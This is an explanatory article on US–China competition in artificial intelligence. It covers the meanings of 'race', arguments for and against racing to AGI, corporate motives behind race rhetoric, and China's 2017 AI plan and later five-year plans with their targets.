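# US–China competition in artificial intelligence: the race, the public positions and military secrecy

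## What the two countries are competing over, and what "race" can mean

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and many officials and executives, above all American ones, describe the competition between them as a race. The Trump administration made the description official in July 2025, when the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* said that the country was in "a race to achieve global dominance" and intended to win. China's government had set its own goal in its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan (the 2017 plan), which committed to making China the world's primary center of AI innovation by 2030. Whether two countries with such goals are racing, and what either could win, depends a good deal on what "race" means.

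### Who competes, and over what

Two governments, their armed forces and a few private companies do most of the competing. In the United States, OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta develop the best-known models, and Nvidia designs the most advanced chips. Their Chinese counterparts include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and ByteDance, while Huawei is trying to build a domestic supply of AI hardware. China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), is the armed force of the Communist Party. Companies and governments do not always want the same thing. Nvidia designed its H20 chip to satisfy American rules on sales to China, but the US government banned the chip's export in April 2025, as the analyst Paul Triolo recounts in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*.

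The two countries compete most visibly over frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. American companies mostly keep theirs closed and charge for access. Most of China's leading developers release open-weight models, publishing the trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model turns an input into an output) so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the model. They do this partly for commercial reasons. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, they give models away to attract users and then sell services around them.

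Training and running these models takes very large numbers of specialized chips, whose combined computing power is called "compute". *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026) estimates that US firms control roughly 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese firms around ten percent. China has less money to spend on data centers, and US export controls limit the advanced chips, chipmaking tools and related services it can buy.

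The two countries also compete to put AI to use in factories, hospitals, offices and phones, at home and abroad. Foreign users bring in revenue and also enlarge a country's AI "ecosystem", and the White House states on its *AI Action Plan* web page that whoever has the largest ecosystem will set the global standards. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by the security analysts Kahl and Mitre, quotes David Sacks, the administration's AI "czar", as saying that America is winning if 80 percent of the world uses American technology and losing if 80 percent uses Chinese technology.

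The PLA uses the word "intelligentization" for building AI into its weapons, command and planning, a stage it places after mechanization (engines and armor) and informatization (sensors, computers and networks). Military-civil fusion is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into military development. The 2017 plan already called for soldiers and civilians to share "innovation resources" (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). Kahl and Mitre think the policy gives China a structural advantage in turning commercial technology into military capability. Triolo thinks Americans largely misunderstand the policy, and says the companies building China's most advanced models have little or no connection with the military.

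Outsiders find it especially hard to observe the military use of AI in decision support systems, software that gathers and interprets information and suggests choices to a commander. A satellite can photograph a new missile silo but not a change in how a headquarters plans. Analysts call the general problem opacity, meaning that outsiders lack reliable information about what a government or army has, does or intends.

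### Three meanings of "race"

In one sense, a "race" is a contest to reach a capability threshold, and whoever crosses it first keeps the lead afterwards. The threshold is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people across most mental tasks, though some writers set it at superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also cites Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who have both argued that democracies need to get there before authoritarian states do.

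Definitions of AGI differ, so the race has no agreed finish line. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reserves the term for systems at least as proficient as the most competent humans at most cognitive tasks. The Brookings definition requires only human-level performance. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, includes self-improvement in his definition. A few researchers hold that AGI has already arrived. If they are right, reaching it did not by itself settle the competition between the two countries.

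Since September 2026, the term "super intelligence" has added to the confusion. After a summit in Washington, the White House announced that the American and Chinese presidents had agreed to use it instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or "SI", to mean advanced AI in general, so an American official who talks about leading in super intelligence may mean only better chatbots and more data centers.

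Other people use "race" for a long contest over economic and scientific leadership. It has no finish line, and a country can lead in one field while trailing in another. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, prefers to say that the two countries need to "win the AI future". Wang thinks that for the United States this means more electric power, a revived manufacturing base, and companies and workers who use the technology. Such a contest may not have a single winner. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likens it to competition between technology platforms, where the total value grows and several competitors can prosper at once.

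In an arms race, by contrast, each side builds mainly because the other does, and neither needs a prize to aim for. International relations scholars explain this pattern with the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, and both end up more armed. Pete Hegseth, the US defense secretary, has said that military AI will be a race and that "speed wins". Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that nobody can win such a race in any lasting way without conquering the rival, destroying its ability to do AI research or threatening it into permanent submission. They suspect that policymakers who talk of winning have not considered what it would require.

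American policy mixes these meanings. In the Action Plan, the administration compares AI to the space race, which had a clear end when astronauts landed on the Moon. The administration also promises military benefits, economic benefits and influence over standards. No single event will decide who gets the economic benefits or the influence over standards.

Mixing these senses of "race" causes trouble because a claim can be true in one sense and false in another. Kahl and Mitre think American companies are narrowly ahead in the race to AGI, with the best Chinese models only months behind. But they don't think the United States is ahead in using AI in physical industry. China leads the world in installing industrial robots, and some of its "dark factories" run around the clock without human workers. In an arms race, even a real American lead may offer little comfort, since it gives China a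 reason to build faster.

### Decisive strategic advantage

Racing to a threshold makes sense only if the first to cross it gains a lasting advantage. A lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals is called a decisive strategic advantage. Wang traces the idea to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the standard was "complete world domination". Triolo points out that Bostrom was not writing about great-power rivalry. American officials and think tanks later applied the idea to China, and it now accounts for much of the urgency in Washington.

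*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sets out the reasoning behind a race for permanent dominance. At some point AI systems do most of the work of AI research, so progress no longer depends on human experts. Because the leader's systems do this work better than anyone else's, its lead grows. The leader then uses them to develop military technology, such as cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, tightly coordinated drone swarms, and missile defenses good enough to undermine nuclear deterrence. By using this military superiority, or merely threatening to, it can force every other AI program to stop, which makes its position permanent. This reasoning assumes that the leader can control the systems it has built.

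Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* has reportedly been influential in US policy circles, thought it plausible that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if AI set off a rapid enough acceleration. Suppose that capability, by some measure, doubles every year and one country is six months ahead. That country is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival, and the ratio stays the same as long as both keep up that pace. If automated research cut the doubling time to one month, a six-month lead would amount to six doublings, making the leader 64 times as capable. A short lead can therefore be decisive only if the doubling time shrinks and the follower cannot copy what the leader has done.

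Neither condition is certain to hold. Arbel and Tokson expect returns to diminish as hardware and electricity become the bottlenecks, and they stress how quickly knowledge about AI spreads. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model (one that works through intermediate steps before answering), in September 2024, and DeepSeek had a model of the same kind four months later. Wang doubts that the United States could keep a monopoly on superintelligence any better than it kept one on the atomic bomb, unless the advantage were immediately decisive. Rendall and colleagues, however, think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI developers.

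Roggeveen's comparison with the atomic bomb seems the most helpful way to see what is at stake. The Second World War would surely have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built the weapon first. It is much less clear that coming second mattered as much in the Cold War. So whether a lead of some months is worth great risks depends on how powerful one expects AI to become, and on whether one thinks the United States and China are in a struggle for survival or a long competition for position.

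### From the 2017 plan to the 2026 summits

China's cabinet, the State Council, released its AI plan on July 20, 2017. The plan called AI "a new focus of international competition" and acknowledged that China still lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. On October 7, 2022, the US Commerce Department targeted the last of these weaknesses with the first broad chip controls, which restricted China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to manufacture its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave military reasons for the controls, including China's use of such technology to speed up military decision-making and improve autonomous systems. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1. Triolo thought this showed that Chinese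 firms could build advanced models despite the controls. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, thought people had over-hyped DeepSeek, but suggested that it might become a closer competitor with unlimited compute, which is an argument for keeping the controls.

Donald Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, met three times in 2026. Trump made a state visit to Beijing in May, according to ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). Xi came to the White House on September 24, where the two governments launched a dialogue on AI, according to ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026). At their third meeting, in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi urged that AI always remain under human control and Trump asked for more cooperation in "super intelligence", according to the Chinese account in Xiong (2026), *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer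 China-U.S. relations*.

### Three positions

Americans who want their country to win the AI race believe that the leading country will gain military and economic power over the others, and that the United States must stay ahead of China so that China does not gain that power over it. China's government plans to lead in AI by 2030 and also calls for international cooperation on the risks of AI. A third group, mostly scholars and policy analysts, objects to the idea of a race. Some of them think the word is inaccurate because China does not appear to be racing toward AGI. Others oppose racing as a policy because haste could make AI less safe and war more likely. Many hold both views.

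Part of this disagreement is about values, but much of it is about facts that are hard to establish. The parties disagree about which country is ahead and by what measure, what the PLA does with AI, and how much each military conceals. One analyst may see secrecy as a sign of danger, while another sees it as a reason to distrust every estimate of the danger. They also disagree about whether speeches and summit agreements reveal what either government intends.

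## The American case for winning the race

Supporters of the race give various reasons for it. The strongest version of their argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- AI will decide which countries hold economic and military power.
- An early lead may compound until nobody else can catch up.
- An authoritarian state should not hold that lead.
- If the United States holds back and China does not, the lead passes to China.
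- Therefore the United States should build AI fast and deny China the means to keep up.

### What supporters say for the premises

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, makes the fullest recent statement of this case in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" and imagines what a government could do with 100 million such geniuses. It could assign ten million each to military strategy, drone manufacture, weapons research, intelligence and general science. He thinks a country facing such a rival without powerful AI, or even with AI three years behind, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War.

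The idea that a lead compounds rests mainly on the automation of AI research. The Trump administration's Action Plan gives a more ordinary reason for wanting to be early. It argues that if American companies do not meet the world's demand for AI, other countries will buy from America's rivals and come to depend on them. Switching is expensive once a country's businesses have built on one supplier's chips and models.

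Amodei objects to authoritarian leadership in AI partly because human soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, while a fully automated drone army might not. AI could also sift widely available data to work out the private details of every citizen's life, and Amodei fears that it could make repression permanent. Amodei thinks democracies could misuse AI too, and wants a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons. So the argument for winning the race holds only if the American government would be a safer holder of the same power and China is willing to use AI against other countries as well as its own people.

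David Sacks defended Trump's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI by saying the order had hamstrung American companies "without asking whether China would do the same", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article also quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who used the same reasoning against safety regulation and called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI.

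### Which premises need AGI to be near

Even without AGI, AI could shift economic and military power as electricity and computers did, but no country kept those technologies to itself. Amodei's much stronger claim, that AI will be the dominant source of a nation's power, depends on very capable systems arriving soon. Amodei makes the forecast conditional on scaling laws (the observed tendency of models to improve as developers use more computing power) holding for another year or two. As evidence, Amodei points out that four years earlier models could hardly write a sensible line of code, whereas they now write most of the code at the leading AI developers. Altman similarly predicted in February 2026 that by 2028 most of the world's intellectual capacity could be inside data centers, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026).

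A compounding lead also depends on AI that can greatly speed up its own development, unless the lead comes only from customers' reluctance to switch. The worry about authoritarian government depends only partly on AGI. Existing systems can already be used for surveillance and censorship, but a permanent dictatorship that no longer relies on human soldiers or officials would require far better ones.

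AGI is not part of the argument about restraint, but the argument's strength depends on how fast AI improves. A country that pauses for six months loses only six months if progress is slow, but it could lose the whole contest if a lead compounds. A country that is well ahead can also give up some of its lead to be cautious, so the argument is strongest when the two sides are close.

The timing of AGI matters most for chip policy. If AGI is near, selling China advanced chips helps it get there. If AGI is distant, the case for selling them is stronger, because the sales bring in money and keep Chinese developers dependent on American suppliers. Sacks has argued that it is better for Chinese AI systems to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Transformer reports that another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, dismissed talk of imminent AGI as harmful and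 "effectively proven wrong", a judgment that now looks hasty. But the case for export controls doesn't depend entirely on AGI. The Action Plan defends them partly because advanced compute makes "novel military capabilities" possible, and those could include a targeting system no more intelligent than today's.

### The official line from 2021 to 2026

Washington's case for winning the race predates the Trump administration's version. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body created by Congress, published its final report and titled one half of it "Winning the Technology Competition". Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the technology industry. The commission judged that the United States was not sufficiently prepared and warned that "China's plans, resources and progress should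 concern all Americans". According to Transformer, it recommended more federal money for AI research, a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and commercial AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

Biden's officials concentrated on denying China the computing power needed for advanced AI. They imposed export controls on chips in October 2022, and in January 2025 they proposed the AI Diffusion Framework, a worldwide system of rules on access to compute. Allies objected, and Trump withdrew it.

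On January 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The Action Plan followed in July and opens with Trump's call to "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Sacks said at the plan's release that the United States had to win the race to remain the leading economic and military power, according to Katten's *White House Reveals AI Action Plan*.

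America's AI Action Plan recommends more than 90 actions, many of them domestic, such as removing regulations and speeding up permits for data centers. Abroad, it proposes selling complete packages of American hardware, models and applications to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance" while tightening export controls on China. The tighter controls would use features in advanced chips to check where the chips are, and would restrict components of chipmaking machines as well as the machines themselves. If allies sell China what American companies cannot, the plan calls for considering tariffs against them.

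These aims are in tension. Commenting on the White House text, Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said that talk of "dominance" fits poorly with asking allies to build on American technology. Some allies already worry about depending on American cloud companies and fear that Washington will use that dependence against them, as it has used trade.

The latest strategy is a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed in June 2026. In it, he promises to "secure a decisive and enduring AI advantage against any and all adversaries". The wording recalls the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, but the orders are mostly about buying and using AI. Defense and intelligence agencies had 120 days to revise their purchasing rules so that they could quickly adopt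 the most advanced models from several suppliers. They must also make sure that no company can switch off or alter a system the military depends on. The public text contains no deadline for reaching AGI and does not name China, though the memorandum provides for a classified annex.

Four days before the memorandum, Trump had issued an executive order on AI security. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, interprets the two directives as a turn toward caution after the administration had given companies considerable freedom. An analysis in Lawfare described the new approach as "dominating AI by understanding it", in which the government learns more about frontier models and their risks. The administration still aims to stay ahead, though its methods have changed somewhat.

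### The companies' arguments

OpenAI made its case in a 2025 letter to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which was preparing the Action Plan. The company argued that Trump's policies could ensure that American AI built on democratic principles "continues to prevail over CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). By Transformer's count, the letter mentions China more than 30 times, including in every proposal. OpenAI cited the competition as a reason to build data centers faster, use more AI in government and loosen copyright restrictions on training data. The copyright argument works only if Chinese developers can train on material that American law puts off limits, and if that material makes a real difference to their models.

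Amodei puts more weight on denying chips and chipmaking equipment to adversaries. He credits export controls with a major part of America's overall lead and wants Congress to extend them, starting with two pending bills, MATCH and OVERWATCH. The controls would be part of a larger plan for a coalition of democracies that share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and withhold them from adversaries. Members would also defend one another with AI, coordinate their safety rules and spread the economic benefits, and they would have to reject AI-powered repression. Amodei hopes the advantages of membership would gradually draw in other countries, ideally all of them. In 2024 he called a similar plan an "entente strategy" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research organization.

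Amodei's program differs from the Action Plan's. He thinks it is a mistake to treat AI mainly as an export to spread around the world. He also wants binding domestic regulation that would require independent testing of the most powerful models and let the government block their release. Nvidia, by contrast, has called export controls "misguided" and argued that America wins by "sharing our technologies with the world", according to Transformer. The two companies' commercial interests also differ, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic sells access to models that compete with Chinese ones.

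Altman's public argument has also shifted since the 2025 letter. In a July 2026 article in the *Financial Times*, he proposed an international forum to set safety standards and said no single country should dominate AI, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). The United States would still lead the forum, and countries that followed its rules would get access to the technology.

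### What Altman and Amodei told the Security Council

On September 23, 2026, the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic addressed the United Nations Security Council and asked for international safety standards. Altman said that beating other companies was no reason for rash decisions and denied that a race prevented OpenAI from slowing down. "We have unilaterally slowed down in the past," he said, promising that the company would do so again. Amodei said that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each release safe, but that the risks were too big for any one company to manage. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) notes that both companies had released new models in the week since they first called for pacing the frontier.

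Amodei also proposed that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's commitments, and later build a global alert system. Roytburg (2026) observes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Altman's remark undercuts the industry's usual claim that it cannot escape the race.

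The remark weakens that claim, but less than it may seem, because Altman was talking about rival companies, and a company can delay a product without its country losing the lead. His statement does rule out the strongest form of the argument about restraint, in which any pause is fatal. Supporters of the race can still say that OpenAI was able to slow down because it was ahead, and that export controls helped to keep it there. In that case, the remaining question is how long American companies could pause without the country losing its lead.

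### Do companies promote the race for their own benefit?

Critics had accused the companies of using China as a sales pitch long before the Security Council meeting. In 2017, according to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in public money to keep up. One official later concluded the claim was just a sales pitch.

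A year later Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook (now Meta), testified to the Senate after a scandal over users' data. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead. Two years earlier, he had been courting the Chinese government and had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square.

Military contractors used the argument too. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale won a $249 million defense contract in 2022. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. After Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang bought a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War".

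Opponents of regulation also used the argument. In 2024 California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill to require safety testing of powerful models before release. Andreessen's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website with the warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a political fund, Leading the Future, which raised more than $100 million to back candidates friendly to the industry and oppose policies that might help China get ahead. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer of an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

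Transformer discloses connections of its own. Its main funder, Coefficient Giving, once gave OpenAI $30 million and has close links with Anthropic. The foundation, then called Open Philanthropy, also funded RAND and another research center whose staff helped shape Biden's chip policy. The article nonetheless criticizes all of them. It draws on a paper that its author was writing with several colleagues, who argue that the race story misrepresents China's priorities.

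*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six hearings on AI oversight that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach watched or read about 15 hours of testimony, grouped short passages by theme and found three ideas that industry witnesses often put forward and senators took up. The first two were that AI will bring enormous benefits and that nobody can stop it. Leach calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies are building technology that advances the country's values and interests. Rijul Gupta, who runs the company DeepMedia, warned senators against copying China's state-driven regulation. Nvidia's chief scientist, William Dally, spoke of the need to preserve the American lead. Senator Chris Coons worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the values of the Communist Party.

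The study is good evidence that executives and senators talked about AI in similar ways, but weaker evidence that the senators got the idea from the executives. Coons spoke at the first of the six hearings and may well have been worried already. Leach did the coding alone and does not report how often each theme came up. The witness figures are also inconsistent. In the text, industry representatives make up ten of sixteen participants, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and classifies only eight of them as solely from the technology industry. Leach also assumes that AI will never live up to the companies' promises, which was easier to believe during the hearings than it is now.

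The companies' more recent talk of safety has drawn the same suspicion. According to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Roytburg points out that only a few well-funded companies could easily meet the testing and verification requirements the two firms propose.

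### When an interested party may still be right

The argument for winning could still be right even if some of the people making it stand to profit. Even Transformer acknowledges that some advocates of the race sincerely hold legitimate concerns. In July 2025 The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the race or its importance, although one of those it quoted worked for Wedbush Securities, an investment firm.

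One way to judge a company's sincerity is by what it will give up for its position. Amodei wants the government to have the power to block Anthropic's own models, which could be expensive for the company. But strict rules could hurt smaller rivals more, and critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, according to The Decoder. It would be more convincing if Anthropic supported a rule that hurt Anthropic more than its competitors, or if a company kept citing the Chinese threat even when that helped a rival win a contract.

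Even if the companies are sincere, their premises could be false, and testing them requires facts that the companies do not control. If China had launched a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2017, the project should have left traces, such as very large purchases of chips, a concentration of computing power under state direction and the quiet recruitment of leading researchers. If leads compound, the gap between the best American and Chinese models should widen as AI does more of the research. A gap that stays the same or shrinks would count against the idea, especially if American companies automate their research first. OpenAI could help test the claim about restraint by publishing when it slowed down, for how long, and how much ground its competitors gained during that time.

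Government analysts could do some of this work. The Action Plan calls for regular comparisons of how far the United States, its competitors and its adversaries have adopted AI in their national security services. In the June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the director of national intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing information on foreign AI. Chilukuri noted in 2025 that the country lacked a permanent body for such comparisons, because intelligence agencies study other countries, the Commerce Department studies the United States, and they rarely combine their findings. Government analysts have no models to sell, but they have budgets to defend and usually keep their evidence classified.

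## China's plan to lead by 2030 and its call for cooperation

American supporters of the race assume that China is also trying to lead. China's State Council stated that goal in its 2017 plan and attached dates and sums of money to it. Chinese leaders now also say that AI should benefit every country and that all countries should govern it together. American officials tend to quote the goal of leading, while Chinese diplomats tend to quote the call for cooperation.

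### Three steps to 2030

The plan divides the work into three steps. By 2020 Chinese AI was to be "in step with globally advanced levels". By 2025 China would make major breakthroughs in basic theory, and some of its technologies and applications would lead the world. By 2030 Chinese AI was to be at a world-leading level in both theory and use, and China was to be "the world's primary AI innovation center", in DigiChina's translation. Each step also has a target for the size of the industry, in RMB (the Chinese currency, also called the yuan):

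| Year | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | above 150 billion RMB | above 1 trillion RMB |
| 2025 | above 400 billion RMB | above 5 trillion RMB |
| 2030 | above 1 trillion RMB | above 10 trillion RMB |

The plan does not define either category. Roughly, companies in the core industry sell AI itself, and the related industries grow because of it.

The State Council acknowledged that there was "still a gap" between China's overall level and that of developed countries. Besides the weaknesses in theory, algorithms and chips, it admitted that Chinese institutes and companies had little international influence and that top talent was "far from meeting demand". It also listed strengths, saying that China ranked second in the world in AI papers and patents, led in voice and visual recognition, and had a huge home market that produced a great deal of data. So the plan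 is partly a program for catching up, even though its opening paragraph mentions building a "first-mover advantage".

One of the plan's six main tasks is to integrate military and civilian work on AI. The State Council wanted AI to give "strong support to command and decision-making, military deduction [wargaming], defense equipment" and other uses. Universities, companies and the arms industry were to set up regular channels of communication, and civilian researchers would be encouraged to join major defense projects. Military technology would also be used in civilian products. Defense comes up elsewhere in the plan, including in the goals for 2025 and 2030, but this task takes up only one paragraph of a very long document that also covers fisheries, courtrooms, parcel sorting and care for the elderly.

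The plan lends some support to Amodei's worry about AI and repression. The State Council expected AI to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and to play an "irreplaceable role" in keeping society stable. An American reader could reasonably find that passage more alarming than the one about defense.

### "The primary" center or "a major" one

The plan's best-known phrase may be stronger in English than in Chinese. DigiChina's translators used "primary" for *zhuyao* (主要), which means "main", "principal" or "major". Chinese has no articles and usually does not mark plurals, so the phrase can mean either "the world's main AI innovation center" or "a major world center of AI innovation". In *人工智能规划(réngōngzhìnéng guīhuà): Artificial intelligence plan* (2017), the state newspaper China Daily used the weaker meaning, writing that China should be "one of the major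 artificial intelligence innovation centers globally" by 2030.

"A major center" is at least as natural a translation as "the primary center". Early in the plan, the State Council uses the same Chinese word for "the world's major developed countries", where it obviously refers to several countries. This is better evidence than the state newspaper's wording, because a state newspaper writing for foreigners has a reason to sound modest.

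The difference in translation matters less than it might, because the same sentence also includes the goal of Chinese AI reaching "world-leading levels", and the State Council wrote of occupying the "commanding heights". Both phrases show that the government wants to be at the front. But several countries can be at a world-leading level at once, and the weaker translation leaves room for that. If the goal is to be a major center, China has surely reached it already. Whether China can become the primary one depends on how far the United States gets, which is outside the control of any Chinese plan.

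### What a plan does in China

*China’s Plan to ‘Lead’ in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), by four scholars who translated the plan, warns against reading such documents as orders from the top, as foreigners often do. Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre called the plan "not a moonshot", because the Moon program had one simple objective and the AI plan has a long wish list with little explanation of how to achieve it. Some phrases are there only to soothe rival agencies whose consent the drafters needed. But Creemers also thought it would be a mistake to dismiss the plan as paperwork, because officials had put real political capital into it and would spend a lot of money carrying it out.

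Bureaucratic interests also shaped the plan. In the same brief, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster wrote that the Ministry of Science and Technology, whose influence was waning, had clearly driven it. They noted that the plan ties AI to almost every other science program of note and puts a new implementation office inside that ministry. Triolo and Goodrich (2018) note in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. Triolo and Webster expected Chinese companies to be among the world leaders in several applications by 2030, but thought the plan might not be the deciding factor.

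Once the State Council has set a direction, ministries write their own plans. The industry ministry's plan set concrete metrics through 2020, according to DigiChina's *Translation*. The education ministry wrote a plan for universities, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*.

In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of comments on China's latest five-year plan, Charles Sun of Yale argues that the state makes it cheapest for companies to do what it wants, rather than telling them which models to build. He points to a finance ministry proposal to give domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when government buyers compare bids, and to subsidies that have reportedly cut power costs by up to half for some data centers that use Chinese AI chips. Zhipu AI, a model developer, adapted its models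 to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, because public contracts had come to require it in practice.

The same system can be wasteful, because a national goal can prompt a lot of activity in China that achieves little of what its drafters wanted. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says local governments raced to build data centers to meet their targets, often without checking whether the grid could supply them or whether anyone needed the computing power. The new five-year plan is meant to restrain them.

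### From "AI Plus" to the new five-year plan

In April 2025 the Politburo, the Communist Party's leadership body of about two dozen officials, held a study session on AI. There, Xi called for self-reliance in the technology and a strong focus on practical uses. Both themes recur in the plans that followed.

In August 2025 the State Council issued its "AI Plus" policy, which promotes the use of AI in virtually every industry and part of society between 2025 and 2035. The policy also stresses research along several paths, more data, computing power and talent, and a flourishing open-source ecosystem, according to a summary attached to CSET's translation of *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative*. Its numerical targets are adoption rates for AI agents and "intelligent terminals" (phones, computers and other devices with AI built in), which should exceed 70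 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to KrASIA's *China's roadmap to integrate AI across its economy through 2035*. By 2035 AI should be the backbone of the economy and society.

Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, argues that Beijing wants control of artificial general intelligence (AGI) as well as widespread use of AI, and regards the two as reinforcing each other. Whether China is pursuing AGI is one of the main disputes between supporters of the race and their critics.

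The Party's Central Committee approved priorities for the 2026–2030 five-year plan in October 2025, and the legislature adopted the detailed plan in March 2026. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, counts 52 mentions of AI in the detailed plan, up from six in the 2021 plan. Triolo thinks AI has gone from one priority among many to the organizing idea for transforming industry.

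The new plan is openly competitive. In EUCLERA's translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, China must "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". The government promises "extraordinary measures" to support advanced technology, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). In the same article, the researcher Meicen Sun says that five years earlier Chinese science officials still worried mostly about falling too far behind the United States.

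The drafters are still working around the shortage of chips. Schaefer points to a national network that would send computing jobs to underused data centers, and to a push to move companies onto large cloud providers. China's cloud utilization rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, so many of its scarce AI chips sit in small, scattered facilities that use them inefficiently. Schaefer says the drafters favor these measures because the state can do little more to speed up chip engineering but can still reduce waste.

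### Progress against the 2017 targets

China's industry minister said in March 2026 that the country's core AI industry had been worth more than 1.2 trillion yuan (about $174 billion) in 2025, according to Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026). By this official count, the industry reached three times its target for 2025 and has already passed its target for 2030.

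The figure is less certain than it looks. Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) presents it as an estimate by the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research institute under the industry ministry, so it does not independently confirm the minister's number. The institute has also led the drafting of standards that define the AI sector and set out which companies belong to it. If China needed such standards in 2026, the industry measured in 2025 may not be the one the planners had in mind in 2017. A result three times the target probably reflects some combination of extraordinary growth, a low target and a broad definition.

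Applications made up 55 percent of the industry in 2025 and basic infrastructure 38 percent, according to the institute. Models and software frameworks made up only 7 percent, or about 84 billion yuan ($12 billion). They grew fastest, however, by 189 percent in a year. China could therefore pass the trillion-yuan mark mainly by selling AI-equipped products and the hardware behind them. The industry's size is a fair measure of commercial success but a poor guide to who has the best models.

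Related industries are harder to assess. In March 2026 the head of China's main planning agency, Zheng Shanjie, predicted that they would be worth more than 10 trillion yuan by 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's AI-related industries to top 10t yuan by 2030* (2026). This matches the target set in 2017. Almost any business that uses AI might count as related, so officials will have much freedom to decide whether China has met the target.

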